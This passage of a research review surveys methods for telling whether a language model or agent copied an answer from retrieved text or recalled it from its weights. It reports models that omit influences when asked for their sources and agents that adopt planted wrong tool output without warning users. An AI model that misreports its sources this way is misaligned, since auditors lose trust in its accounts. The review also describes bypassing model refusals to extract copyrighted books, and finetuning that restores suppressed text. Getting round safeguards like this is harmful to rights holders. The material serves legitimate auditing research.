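The divergence is zero when the distributions are the same and at most about 0.69 with natural logarithms. If we simplify the example to two outcomes, the right year or anything else, the divergence is about 0.01 for the iPhone and 0.58 for the obscure date. Abbas and colleagues' own detector uses a similar quantity, the change in entropy, where entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible words.

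They compared these methods on the same claims, using the labels from the date test. The scores below are AUROCs, which give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

| Method | AUROC, average of six models |
|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence at the date | 0.79 |
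| Change in entropy at the date | 0.79 |
| With and without the passages, averaged over the sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Leave-one-out, largest score | 0.61 |
| Support from any retrieved passage | 0.51 |

In this comparison, ContextCite was run only on Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 0.507, while leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the same claims. Deletion methods measure how much a passage contributes to an answer's probability. That contribution can be small when another passage or the weights can supply the same fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to find influential parts of the context, not to detect recall from the weights, so the low score doesn't mean it fails at its intended task.

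### Why the scores are too weak to act on

Comparing probabilities with and without the passages shows whether a model can produce a fact from its weights, but the model may still copy that fact from a passage. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value for 220 of the claims without any passages. In the date test, 29 of those counted as memory, and in the other 191 the answer followed the edited passage. Recall was much less common among the 205 claims for which the model couldn't produce the value, where 6 counted as memory. When Abbas and colleagues tested their detector only on claims whose values the model could produce without passages, its AUROC fell from 0.776 to 0.651.

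Claims from memory were also fairly rare, so even a decent detector raised many false alarms. If missing a claim from memory is *c* times as bad as wrongly flagging a sound one, flagging is worthwhile only when more than 1/(1 + *c*) of the flags are correct. If the two errors are equally bad, more than half of the flags must be correct, but the best result on any model was 45%.

Someone who considers a false citation much worse than an unnecessary warning may decide differently. If a missed false citation is three times as bad, flagging breaks even when a quarter of the flags are right. With that weighting, flagging reduced the weighted error total by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, by at most 7% for two of the other five models, and not at all for the remaining three.

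In these tests, the researchers gave the detector the date to examine, which wouldn't happen in use. When it had to find the suspicious number itself, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668. It also needs the model's word probabilities, which the companies behind the leading closed models don't provide in the required form. The date test doesn't need these probabilities and works on any model whose retrieved text the tester can change.

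### What the conflict changes

Editing the passage makes it contradict the weights, whereas in most ordinary runs the retrieved text and the weights agree. The test therefore shows which source the model follows when they disagree, but the model may use a different source when they agree.

In that analysis, Qwen2.5-7B knew the original date for 191 claims (45%) but gave the date from the edited passages. A removal test would find that these answers didn't depend on the passages, since the model could still give the original date without them. The substitution test finds that they did, because editing the passages changes the date. Both results are correct because these cases are overdetermined, meaning that either the passage or the weights could supply the original date. The edit shows only that the model follows the passage when the two conflict.

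The test can also suggest that a model answered from its weights when it actually copied the answer from the text. The model may have read the date from the passage in the original run, then rejected the edited date because it looked odd. The edited text may also contain other clues to the original answer. A passage that dates the iPhone to 1967 but says that it came six years after the first iPod still points to 2007. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) describes a way to reduce this risk by checking that a second model can get the intended answer from each version of the text, but warns that some edited evidence may still imply the original answer.

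Researchers can avoid the conflict by changing every name, so that the text no longer describes anything the model knows. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) uses two matching sets of documents, one about real people and places and one with invented names. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The facts keep the same structure, so a question takes the same reasoning in both sets, but memory helps only with the real names. The difference between a model's scores on the two sets measures how much it gains from its weights. Giving models the relevant documents reduced this advantage but didn't remove it.

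Brilli and Georgila (2026), in *Identity or Evidence?*, replaced the names in 96 questions about biology papers with meaningless labels and deleted increasing amounts of the passage that contained the answer. With the full passage, Claude Opus 5 answered 99.0% correctly whether or not it saw the names. With two thirds of the words gone, it scored 86.5% with names and 77.1% without. With the whole passage gone, it scored 53.1% and 39.6%. The names, and whatever the model remembered about them, made a difference only when some or all of the passage was missing. Part of the difference may instead come from the labels, which can make a question harder to reason about.

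Because these comparisons average over many questions, they can show that a model tends to use what it remembers, but not whether a particular sentence came from memory.

### Edited sources in agent runs

In all the tests so far, the model receives its documents and answers once, except in one SynthWorlds task where models follow links between pages. An agent chooses its own searches and may look again if a result seems wrong, so a tester has to edit every result that contains the fact, not just one page.

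Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with live web search. The agents wrote their own queries, and another model rewrote the results to contain a wrong answer, such as naming the former German chancellor Olaf Scholz as the current one. The agents gave the planted answer in 68.0% of the runs in which they saw it. As in the date test, plausibility made a large difference. When the planted answer was absurd, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, the figure was 12.6%.

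Yang and colleagues also asked each question three times without tools and selected the ones that a model got right at least twice. The weights could clearly supply the answers to these questions, but agents still gave the planted answer 56.4% of the time. We can't attribute the remaining 43.6% to memory, because an agent may have worked out the true answer from other details in the search results, or given a different wrong answer.

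The results of single-answer tests may not carry over to agents. In one study, when six models ran code and the tool returned a wrong number, they used it 40.2% of the time. When the same output appeared in the prompt as background text, they used it only 3.8% of the time. For search results, the difference was small and in the opposite direction. The setups differed in other ways, such as whether the model could call the tool again, but how a source reaches a model can affect whether the model follows it.

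An agent may also produce the right answer during a run and then not use it. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong number from the code tool, their reasoning contained the correct number in 64% and 73% of cases. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted planted content from search or code included a warning to the user. An auditor who reads only the final answer would see the tool's number and no sign that the model had also produced the correct one.

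In longer runs, a document can affect the result without containing the answer. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) give the example of an agent looking for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first useful page gives only the governor's name, Linda Lingle, which the agent needs to search for her party. To detect these effects, they deleted one document at a time and replayed the rest of the run, then compared the final answer, the next query and the number of steps. Across 23,322 deletions, 35.7% of the documents helped the agent by this measure even though they didn't help a model that read them on their own.

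That share probably overstates how many documents the agent needed. The typical deletion changed nothing, and final answers were on average very slightly better after a deletion. Many deletions must therefore have helped the agent about as much as others hurt it, as we'd expect if any small change to the context can alter the rest of a run. The study also tested only one agent, a 7-billion-parameter model limited to four searches.

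*DataTrace* (2026) describes a similar test on agents that trace faults in data systems. Whenever an agent first reached a key piece of evidence, the software replaced that evidence with a notice that access was restricted. The answer changed in only two of the 17 runs in which the agent had originally found the right cause and seen most of the evidence. In the other 15, the agents may have found the same facts elsewhere or guessed from general knowledge. The researchers didn't repeat the runs with the evidence left in place, so the two changes may be due to chance.

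A tester therefore needs controls, such as replaying the run with no edit and rewording the source without changing its meaning. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) reports that one agent kept its answer after 92.21% of such rewordings. By that measure, rewording alone changed nearly 8% of the answers, about the same as the recall rate Abbas and colleagues found for several models.

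An experimenter who gives every source its own answer from the start doesn't have to edit anything during a run. *AgentHeal* (2026) describes an artificial web of 161 sites, in which each version of an invented article or dataset contains a different value. The value in the agent's answer identifies the version it used, though if there are several exact copies of that version, it doesn't identify which one. Because the works are invented, the agent can't have memorised the value.

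A similar approach might work for code without making the source wrong. The published fix for the Django login bug checks for a missing username and then for a missing password. A tester could reverse the two checks in the copy that the agent can find. The code would still do the same thing, so the agent would have no reason to object. If its patches have the reversed order only in runs with the altered copy, it is copying from that page rather than reciting the original from memory. The test would miss an agent that read the published fix, understood it and wrote its own version.

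## Reading the model's internal state and asking it for its source

Because editing a source itself creates a conflict, researchers have also tried to identify where an answer came from without editing anything, either by measuring what happens inside the model as it writes or by asking the model afterwards.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. For each token, every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations or a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. The weights stay the same from run to run, but the activations depend on the text. If the model works differently when copying a name from a page than when recalling it from its weights, the activations may differ too.

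A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether the model copied an answer through a tool or reproduced it from its weights. To build one, researchers collect many answers whose source they already know, save the activations at a chosen token in each, and train the classifier to predict the source from them. A probe can learn any difference between the two groups of examples, including one unrelated to the source, so the choice of examples matters more than the choice of classifier.

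Brink and colleagues built AttriWiki, a collection of single-source examples in which only the passage or only the weights can supply a name. They tested whether a model could recall a name with a direct question, a short dialogue in which one speaker has forgotten the name, and a text that stops just before the name. They counted the name as known if the model passed any of the three tests. When they left the target name in its Wikipedia passage for the model to copy, they removed a different name, so that every passage had one missing. GPT-4o-mini then added the start of a closing sentence that called for the target name, and the model being tested completed it. This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

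They saved the activations at the first token the model generated and at the last token of the name. Their main probe is a logistic regression on a weighted average of the layers:

*h̄* = *α*₁*h*₁ + *α*₂*h*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*h*ₙ

*p* = *σ*(*w* · *h̄* + *b*), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Each *h* is the hidden state at one layer, and the *α* values are positive and add up to 1. The list *w* holds one coefficient for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The function *σ* turns the total into a probability *p* that the model recalled the name, so a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of 0 gives 0.5. Training sets *α*, *w* and *b* and leaves the language model unchanged.

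The table gives macro-F1 scores on passages from articles that the probe hadn't seen. A label's F1 score combines the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are right with the share of that label's cases that it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the two labels' F1 scores. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Model | Final layer, first token | All layers, first token | All layers, end of name |
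|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.841 | 0.919 | 0.948 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.835 | 0.912 | 0.935 |

Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network raised the best score only to 0.961. Without further training, the logistic regression also reached between 92% and 99.6% accuracy on two other sets of questions. These were easier tests because each contained only one kind of case. In SQuAD, the model could answer only from the passage, and in WebQuestions there was no passage.

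### What the probe may be detecting

Some of the probe's success may come from the wording of the passages. Brink and colleagues trained classifiers on the text alone, and these scored between 0.65 and 0.68. Passages with recalled names used more general encyclopedic words, such as "countries" and "nationalities", while those with copied names used more specific phrases, such as "born in". This makes sense if models mostly remember well-known subjects. The text-only classifiers scored far below the probe, so wording can't explain most of the probe's performance.

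A larger concern is that the answer appears in the passage in every AttriWiki case labelled as context and in none of those labelled as memory. A probe could therefore do well just by detecting exposure, meaning that the answer has already appeared. An investigator can check that in the transcript without reading the model's internal state.

Brink and colleagues tested for this with questions the model could answer from memory. When they added an unrelated passage, the probe still labelled 92% of the answers as recall, so it wasn't just detecting that a passage was present. When the unrelated passage also contained the words of the answer, the logistic regression was 72% accurate and the neural network was 54% accurate, barely better than guessing. The logistic regression evidently uses more than the repeated words, but they still mislead it. Agents often open pages that contain a name they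 also remember, so this weakness would matter in practice.

### Why earlier probes confused two questions

Earlier probes were trained on prompts that contradicted the model's memory. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) told a model that Elvis Presley was a citizen of Japan, then had it complete a sentence about his citizenship. They labelled the answer "Japan" as context and the model's usual answer as memory, and discarded all other answers. Their best probe was right 87% of the time on balanced sets, where guessing would score 50%.

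The labels follow the same logic as counterfactual substitution and are reasonable for these prompts. But every training example contains a false claim that the model either accepts or rejects, so the probe may learn signs of acceptance and rejection, which needn't exist when an agent reads an accurate page. Brink and colleagues make this criticism, and one of the earlier results supports it. The probe could already predict the source to some extent from the activations at the word "Japan", before the model had reached the sentence it had to complete. There was not yet an answer whose origin the activations could record, so the probe must have been predicting whether the model would accept the false claim.

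On this type of conflicting prompt, the AttriWiki probe scored between 0.77 and 0.81, and the earlier type of probe between 0.64 and 0.76. Brink and colleagues conclude that training without conflicts is better. The comparison doesn't isolate that choice, because the AttriWiki probe also combined all the layers and read a different token. The earlier probe did better for Qwen on questions about companies and products (0.76 against 0.63), probably because AttriWiki contains almost no facts about who owns or makes a product.

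### Attention heads for each route

Probes can show that the activations differ, but not which parts of the model do the copying or recalling. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat et al., 2025) looks for these parts among the attention heads, the components in each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads.

They compared two settings. In one, the model read an altered passage and gave its false answer. In the other, it had no passage and answered correctly from its weights. They traced each answer back through the network to estimate how much each head had contributed to it, and calculated a difference for every head:

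*D* = (average contribution with the altered passage) − (average contribution with no passage)

The researchers labelled the 100 heads with the highest values "in-context heads" and the 100 with the lowest "parametric heads". They checked the labels by switching heads off. In Llama, removing the top 20 heads for the source the model was using (context or weights) lowered the score by 14% to 64%, depending on the questions and passages, while removing random heads made almost no difference. Heads chosen on one set of questions also mattered on another. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the model relies on these heads to answer.

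But the two groups aren't cleanly divided. Removing in-context heads also hurt the model when it had no passage to read, because some of these heads process the question, while others copy the answer. *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also found that the two kinds of knowledge travel through distinct sets of heads, but *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that highly influential heads contribute to both at once. An investigator therefore can't assume that an answer came from the context just because a "context head" was active.

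Kahardipraja and colleagues built a source detector from the attention heads that copy text. It distinguished copied from recalled answers with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 across three models. The heads' attention also pointed to the right token in the passage in 84% to 97% of cases. Using attention this way could improve on matching an output to the agent's log, because it locates the text the model was drawing on rather than text that looks similar. But the researchers trained the detector on altered passages, so it may have the same weakness as the earlier probes.

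Even an accurate detector may respond to something that has little effect on which source the model uses. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* tests for this by changing how authoritative a claim in the context sounds. The researchers found a pattern in the activations that tracked authority, then swapped its values between otherwise matching prompts. This reproduced 30% to 68% of the shift in which source the model followed, so the pattern influences the choice but doesn't fully explain it. A pattern learned on a different task closed 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for one learned on the same task. A probe trained on Wikipedia names may transfer just as poorly to computer code.

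### Asking the model where its answer came from

It is much easier to ask the model for its source than to examine its activations. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, investigated how models produce their replies to this question. They used two OLMo and two Qwen3 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and started from 155 simple facts. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question, and then reported whether the answer came from the document ("context") or its own knowledge ("knowledge"). For the capital of France, the runs looked like this:

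| Document | Answer | Report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

There are three possible explanations for the model's reports about its source. When asked, the model might reread the document, check whether its answer fits what it learned in training, or use a trace left from when it produced the answer.

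To separate these explanations, the researchers edited the model's key-value cache, which stores numbers for each token at every layer so that later tokens can use them. The numbers stored for "Paris" depend on the text before it, so they are different after a sentence about France than after one about snow. Researchers can therefore change the stored state without changing the visible words.

In the first experiment, a model read a document saying that the capital was Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the document's stored state, or replaced it with that of an irrelevant sentence, and asked the model for its source. None of the four models ever changed its report, although each could quote the replacement sentence when asked. Adding a supporting document after a model had answered from memory didn't change its report either. The models evidently weren't rereading the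 document to decide which source to report.

The second experiment used pairs of runs with the same question and answer but different documents. The researchers copied the stored state for the question and answer from one run into the other and left the document unchanged. Every report followed the copied state. For example, a model whose document was about snow reported "context" if the copied state came from a run with a supporting document. The answer was "Paris" in both runs, so the model can't have changed its report by judging the answer against its own knowledge. With longer Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2% to 100% of the reports followed the copied state.

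The researchers had to copy the state for both the question and the answer to get such consistent results. Copying the question's state alone worked well for some models and documents but changed as few as 7% of the reports for others.

On the two smaller models, shifting the stored values in a direction learned from other facts also reversed nearly all the reports. Applying the same shift while the models were answering changed their answers. When the document gave a false answer and the model was instructed to use it, the shift made OLMo give the remembered answer in 71% of cases and Qwen in 51%. The state behind the reports therefore seems to be related to which source the model uses.

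These experiments show that the reports draw on a trace of the earlier computation and are not just guesses based on the visible text. They don't show that the reports are generally accurate, because the researchers kept only the runs in which both the answer and the report were as expected. Afendulev and colleagues also leave open whether the trace records that the model used a relevant document or only that one was available.

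Compaction can destroy the trace, because the model processes the summary as new text and the stored state for the original answer is gone. A later report on the source would have to rely on the summary, so it is better to ask right after the answer and save the reply in the log. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason not to wait. In tests of six Gemma 3 and Llama models, source attribution was almost perfect on single trials, but the pattern of errors changed after a delay, when the models did better on items that had come from outside the model.

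### How accurate the reports are

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, checked models' reports with a removal test. They gave a model a question with a suggested answer and told it to end its reply by naming any supplied information it had relied on. They then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They classed the suggestion as influential if the model had followed it but gave the same answer in at most one of the four reruns. They classed it as non-influential if the model hadn't followed it, or had followed it and gave the same answer in at least three reruns. They discarded cases where the model had followed the suggestion and gave the same answer in exactly two reruns.

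The score, balanced accuracy, is the average of how often the model credited an influential suggestion and how often it correctly left out a non-influential one. A model that always credits the suggestion, or never does, scores 0.50. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 credited 55%, but also wrongly credited 23% of the non-influential ones. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions and 65% of non-influential ones, so its reports gave very little information about which suggestions had mattered.

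These figures show that a model can change its answer because of something in its context and then omit that influence when told to name what it relied on. They don't measure how often leading agents misreport what they took from their tools, because all of these suggestions came from a user, and models may be more willing to credit a web page.

Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models to give better reports. They took each model's own responses, rewrote only the final line to match the result of the removal test, and trained the model on these examples. The examples covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. Balanced accuracy on user suggestions rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. When the training covered user suggestions alone, reports about other kinds of information got worse. The fully trained Qwen3-8B was still wrong in about one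 in six responses, usually because it confused agreeing with a source and depending on it.

They also trained a model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning. Its reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its final answer stayed at 0.50, so auditors have reason to read both.

### Using these methods on an agent

Probes and edits to stored states require access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for the leading closed models. The companies that make those models could run these tests. Anyone can ask a model for its source, but the replies need to be checked with something like the removal test.

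The studies of internal states used open models of up to 32 billion parameters, mostly on short factual answers. Afendulev and colleagues' main dialogues were under 300 tokens long, while an agent's transcript can run to millions. Each model also needs its own probe, so the work has to be repeated when the model changes, though it takes modest resources. Brink and colleagues spent $2.33 on GPT-4o-mini and up to ten hours on one graphics processor to add a model.

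Deciding what to measure is harder in a longer output. Brink and colleagues' method works well when the answer is a name but struggles when no single name carries the information. Most tokens in the two-line fix for the Django login bug are ordinary Python, and several are almost fully determined by the tokens before them. Researchers could build a collection like AttriWiki for code, with published fixes that a model can reproduce without seeing them and newer fixes that it can only copy. They would also need examples in which the model derived the fix, since a probe with only two labels would have to label such a fix as copied or recalled.

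### When the page and the weights agree

These inferences are least certain when either source could have supplied the answer. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of predicting whether a document was in a model's training data. Its method uses the difference between the model's hidden states with and without the document in context. Across nine model variants, the AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.95, while methods based on the probability of the document's text scored no more than 0.60.

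The documents from the training data were Wikipedia passages from before March 2017, and the others dated from after February 2018, so the method may partly detect newer subject matter. Matching the topics more closely changed the results only slightly, but the signal collapsed on another benchmark. Yu and colleagues attribute this to confounding between subject areas. They also say that their method detects whether the model saw a document in training and doesn't establish the source of any single answer.

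The other methods differ on which label is correct. In the run where the document says that the capital of France is Paris, Afendulev and colleagues expected the report "context" and dropped runs that gave a different one. Under Zhou and colleagues' definition, the correct report is "none", because the model would have answered "Paris" anyway. On similar questions, Brink and colleagues' probe labelled 87.1% of the answers as coming from the context. They take this to mean that models prefer the context when both sources are available, but the probe's sensitivity to repeated names could produce the same result.

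When the document and the model's weights both supply the answer, removing the document can't show which one the model used. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that looking for a single source may be a mistake here. They found that when several sources agree, their contributions build up from layer to layer, and the size of this build-up determines how strongly they influence the output. If so, the model may have read "Paris" in the document and recalled it in the same step, and a probe that labels each answer as either context or memory can't show that both contributed.

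## Testing what the weights can reproduce

To tell whether an agent recalled a passage or copied it from a page, we first need to know whether its weights could have supplied it. Brink and colleagues checked this for single names by asking the model a few questions. For longer texts, researchers use extraction. They give the model the opening of a text, without tools or a copy of the rest, and measure how much of its continuation matches the original.

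Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, give the example of Llama 3.1 70B, which continues the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" with word-for-word text from the first Harry Potter book. They treat memorisation as a property of the model and extraction as something that happens in its outputs. Nobody can yet identify the weights that hold a passage, so researchers must infer memorisation from what the model writes.

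### Why the match has to be long

A model can also match a text because the text is easy to predict. The probability that it writes a given passage is the product of the probabilities of each token, given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 50%, the model will write a 10-token passage about once in a thousand attempts, but a 50-token passage only about once in a quadrillion. To write the 50-token passage in 60% of attempts, it would need a probability of about 99% for each token, and ordinary prose is rarely that predictable. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

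In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of length on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They gave it 50-token openings from 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and from 5,000 newer passages, and counted how often it continued the passage word for word.

| Length of the continuation | Passages in the training data | Newer passages |
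|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The model can't have memorised passages that didn't exist when it was trained, so predictability alone could account for about a quarter of the 10-token matches (1.84/7.54). At 50 tokens, the figure for newer passages comes from a single match, whose text turned out to be in the training data.

The two-line fix for the Django login bug is closer in length to the 10-token passages than to the 50-token ones. When GPT-5.2 wrote the right condition from a fragment of the title, it may have recalled the condition or predicted it without having memorized it. A researcher could estimate how likely prediction is by testing the model on similar two-line fixes written after its training.

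Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a formal test. They score a passage by how readily the model produces it, and score *N* comparable passages that the model can't have seen. Then they calculate:

*p* = (1 + number of unseen passages with at least as high a score) / (*N* + 1)

If a passage scores higher than all 99 unseen passages, *p* is 1/100. A researcher who claims memorisation only at that level will wrongly claim it for at most 1% of unseen passages, provided that the 99 are comparable to the passage being tested.

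The test also guards against prompts that reveal the answer. Given such a prompt, a model that can follow instructions will repeat a sentence whether or not it has seen it before, so the unseen sentences score just as high and the test finds no evidence of memorisation. A subtler procedure searches for a short prompt that makes the model write a chosen sentence. It worked on Llama 2 13B for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training.

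### How many attempts it takes

Because a model's output is partly random, one failed attempt tells us little. If each attempt independently reproduces a passage with probability *q*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

For a passage with *q* = 0.01:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
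| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 230 | 90.1% |
| 300 | 95.1% |

For a 90% chance, we solve 0.99ⁿ = 0.10 for the number of attempts, *n*, which gives *n* = ln 0.10 / ln 0.99, or about 229.

With an open model, researchers can calculate *q* directly from the token probabilities. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) does this for a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of continuing the passage exactly, so 15 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one exact copy. But when the model always chose the most likely next token, it wrote a slightly different version, so a test that used only that output and required an exact match would have missed the passage. The exact text and two close variants had a combined probability of 35.8%.

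A model can also memorise a passage that is still almost impossible to extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. For each pair, they used the score of the highest-scoring passage in the later book as the threshold for memorisation. They first had to remove quotations of older works from the later books. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which they paired with *The Hunger Games*, quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

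By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was text that the model had a 95% chance of reproducing exactly within 100,000 attempts. A passage right at the threshold has a *q* of about 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts per second, the model would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of producing it. An agent given the same opening would practically never write that passage, so meeting this standard doesn't make recall a realistic explanation for an agent's output.

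### Books recovered from commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They used thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States. They gave each model a sentence or two from the beginning of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the reply matched the book closely enough, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers bypassed the models' refusals.

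Over thousands of words, even a model that knows a book well makes small slips. The researchers allowed for these in how they matched the output to the book:

1. They found all the runs of words that appeared in both texts in the same order.
2. They joined neighbouring runs separated by at most two words, and dropped any result shorter than 20 words.
3. They joined the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, and dropped anything shorter than 100 words.
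4. They counted the matching words that were left, excluding the gaps, and divided by the length of the book.

This is a cautious measure, since it ignores short matches and can miss passages that the model wrote out of order. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest match, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
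| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Matches this long can't be due to chance, and the only text the researchers supplied from the book was its opening sentences. But the table isn't a ranking of how much the models memorised, because the researchers used different settings for each model and mostly reported the most successful run. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced at least 94% of four books. Even 4.0% of this book is about 3,200 words.

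As a control, the researchers tried to extract a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended. All four models failed to continue its opening. They also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in Books3, a collection of pirated books that many developers have used for training. A failed extraction therefore looks the same for a book that a model probably saw and one that it can't have seen.

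GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. When the researchers started from the openings of later chapters, they extracted other memorised text. With *A Game of Thrones*, they extracted nothing from GPT-4.1 that met their standard, but its output had the right characters and followed the plot. An agent that drew on its weights in this way would produce no long passage matching the source.

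### The dispute over finetuned models

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had memorised text that they refused to reproduce. They finetuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries from 81 books that weren't in those examples. Models finetuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced long passages by other authors. The longest match from the three models was over 460 words. Murakami's novels can't have supplied the other authors' text, so it must already have been in the weights.

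The study also tested Llama-3.1-405B, which Meta has released in two versions, one from before instruction training and one from after. The earlier version reproduced passages of up to 2,680 words. The instruction-trained version reproduced very little, but finetuning brought much of the text back. Instruction training had evidently suppressed the text without removing it, so testing only the instruction-trained version without finetuning would have missed most of what the weights held.

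The study claims that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. This figure is the share of the book's words that fall within a match of at least five words in any of the 100 outputs for each excerpt. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026), who also worked on the book-extraction study, accepts the long passages as genuine extraction but rejects this measure. Cooper argues that a phrase like "two cups on the table" is too short to show memorisation. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the measure gave 20% to 51% coverage even though no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words.

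Cooper's other main objection is that the summaries may have revealed some of the text, since they kept the names and the order of events. Liu and colleagues excluded words from a match if they were part of a five-word sequence also in the prompt. But a summary might mention Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. If the model then writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and the book has the same words, the measure counts them as memorised, although the model could have assembled them from the summary.

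Cooper also criticises the study for not reporting how long the matches were. One version of the paper does report the lengths, and they partly support each side. For authors outside the models' finetuning data, coverage averaged 48.5%. Over three quarters of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more. By the stricter 50-word standard, the models reproduced roughly 3% of an average book. But GPT-4o's long matches covered 68.9% of *Coraline*, which is strong evidence that it had memorised most of that book.

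That version also reports how much the measure finds by chance. Coverage between two unrelated books averaged 0.9%, and a finetuned model's outputs for one book covered 11.1% of an unrelated book. The second figure is a reason to be cautious about five-word matches, but neither control tests whether a summary gives away the book it summarizes. To test that, researchers would have to run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, as Cooper recommends.

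Liu and colleagues did find that the similarity between a summary and its excerpt barely predicted the length of the longest match, with correlations within ±0.09. Leaked wording is therefore unlikely to explain the long matches, which Cooper doesn't dispute, but the correlations don't show how many of the short ones came from the summaries.

The dispute matters outside research because extraction is becoming evidence in court, as in a German case over song lyrics. Cooper published the critique after actual and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the finetuning study in copyright lawsuits.

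Other researchers have argued that extraction is unreliable evidence in general, because models can complete passages that don't appear verbatim in their training data. In their paper on first principles, Cooper and colleagues reply that the training data may still have contained near-copies of those passages. They add that a comparison with unseen text already accounts for what a model can produce without memorising it.

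### Memorised benchmark tasks

Many bug fixes are too short for an extraction test to be convincing. Researchers can instead withhold information that a model would need to work out the answer, and see whether it still answers correctly. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet received only the text of a bug report, with no code or list of files, and had to name the files that the fix had changed.

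They compared SWE-bench Verified with 500 BeetleBox reports on five other popular Python projects, and with two sets of 2025 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds new bugs. Each cell lists the result for Claude 3.5, then Claude 3.7.

| Source of the bug reports | Named every changed file | Named at least one |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0%, 63.2% | 72.8%, 71.0% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2%, 12.0% | 43.0%, 44.6% |
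| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4%, 19.3% | 34.9%, 38.5% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0%, 8.0% | 34.0%, 30.0% |

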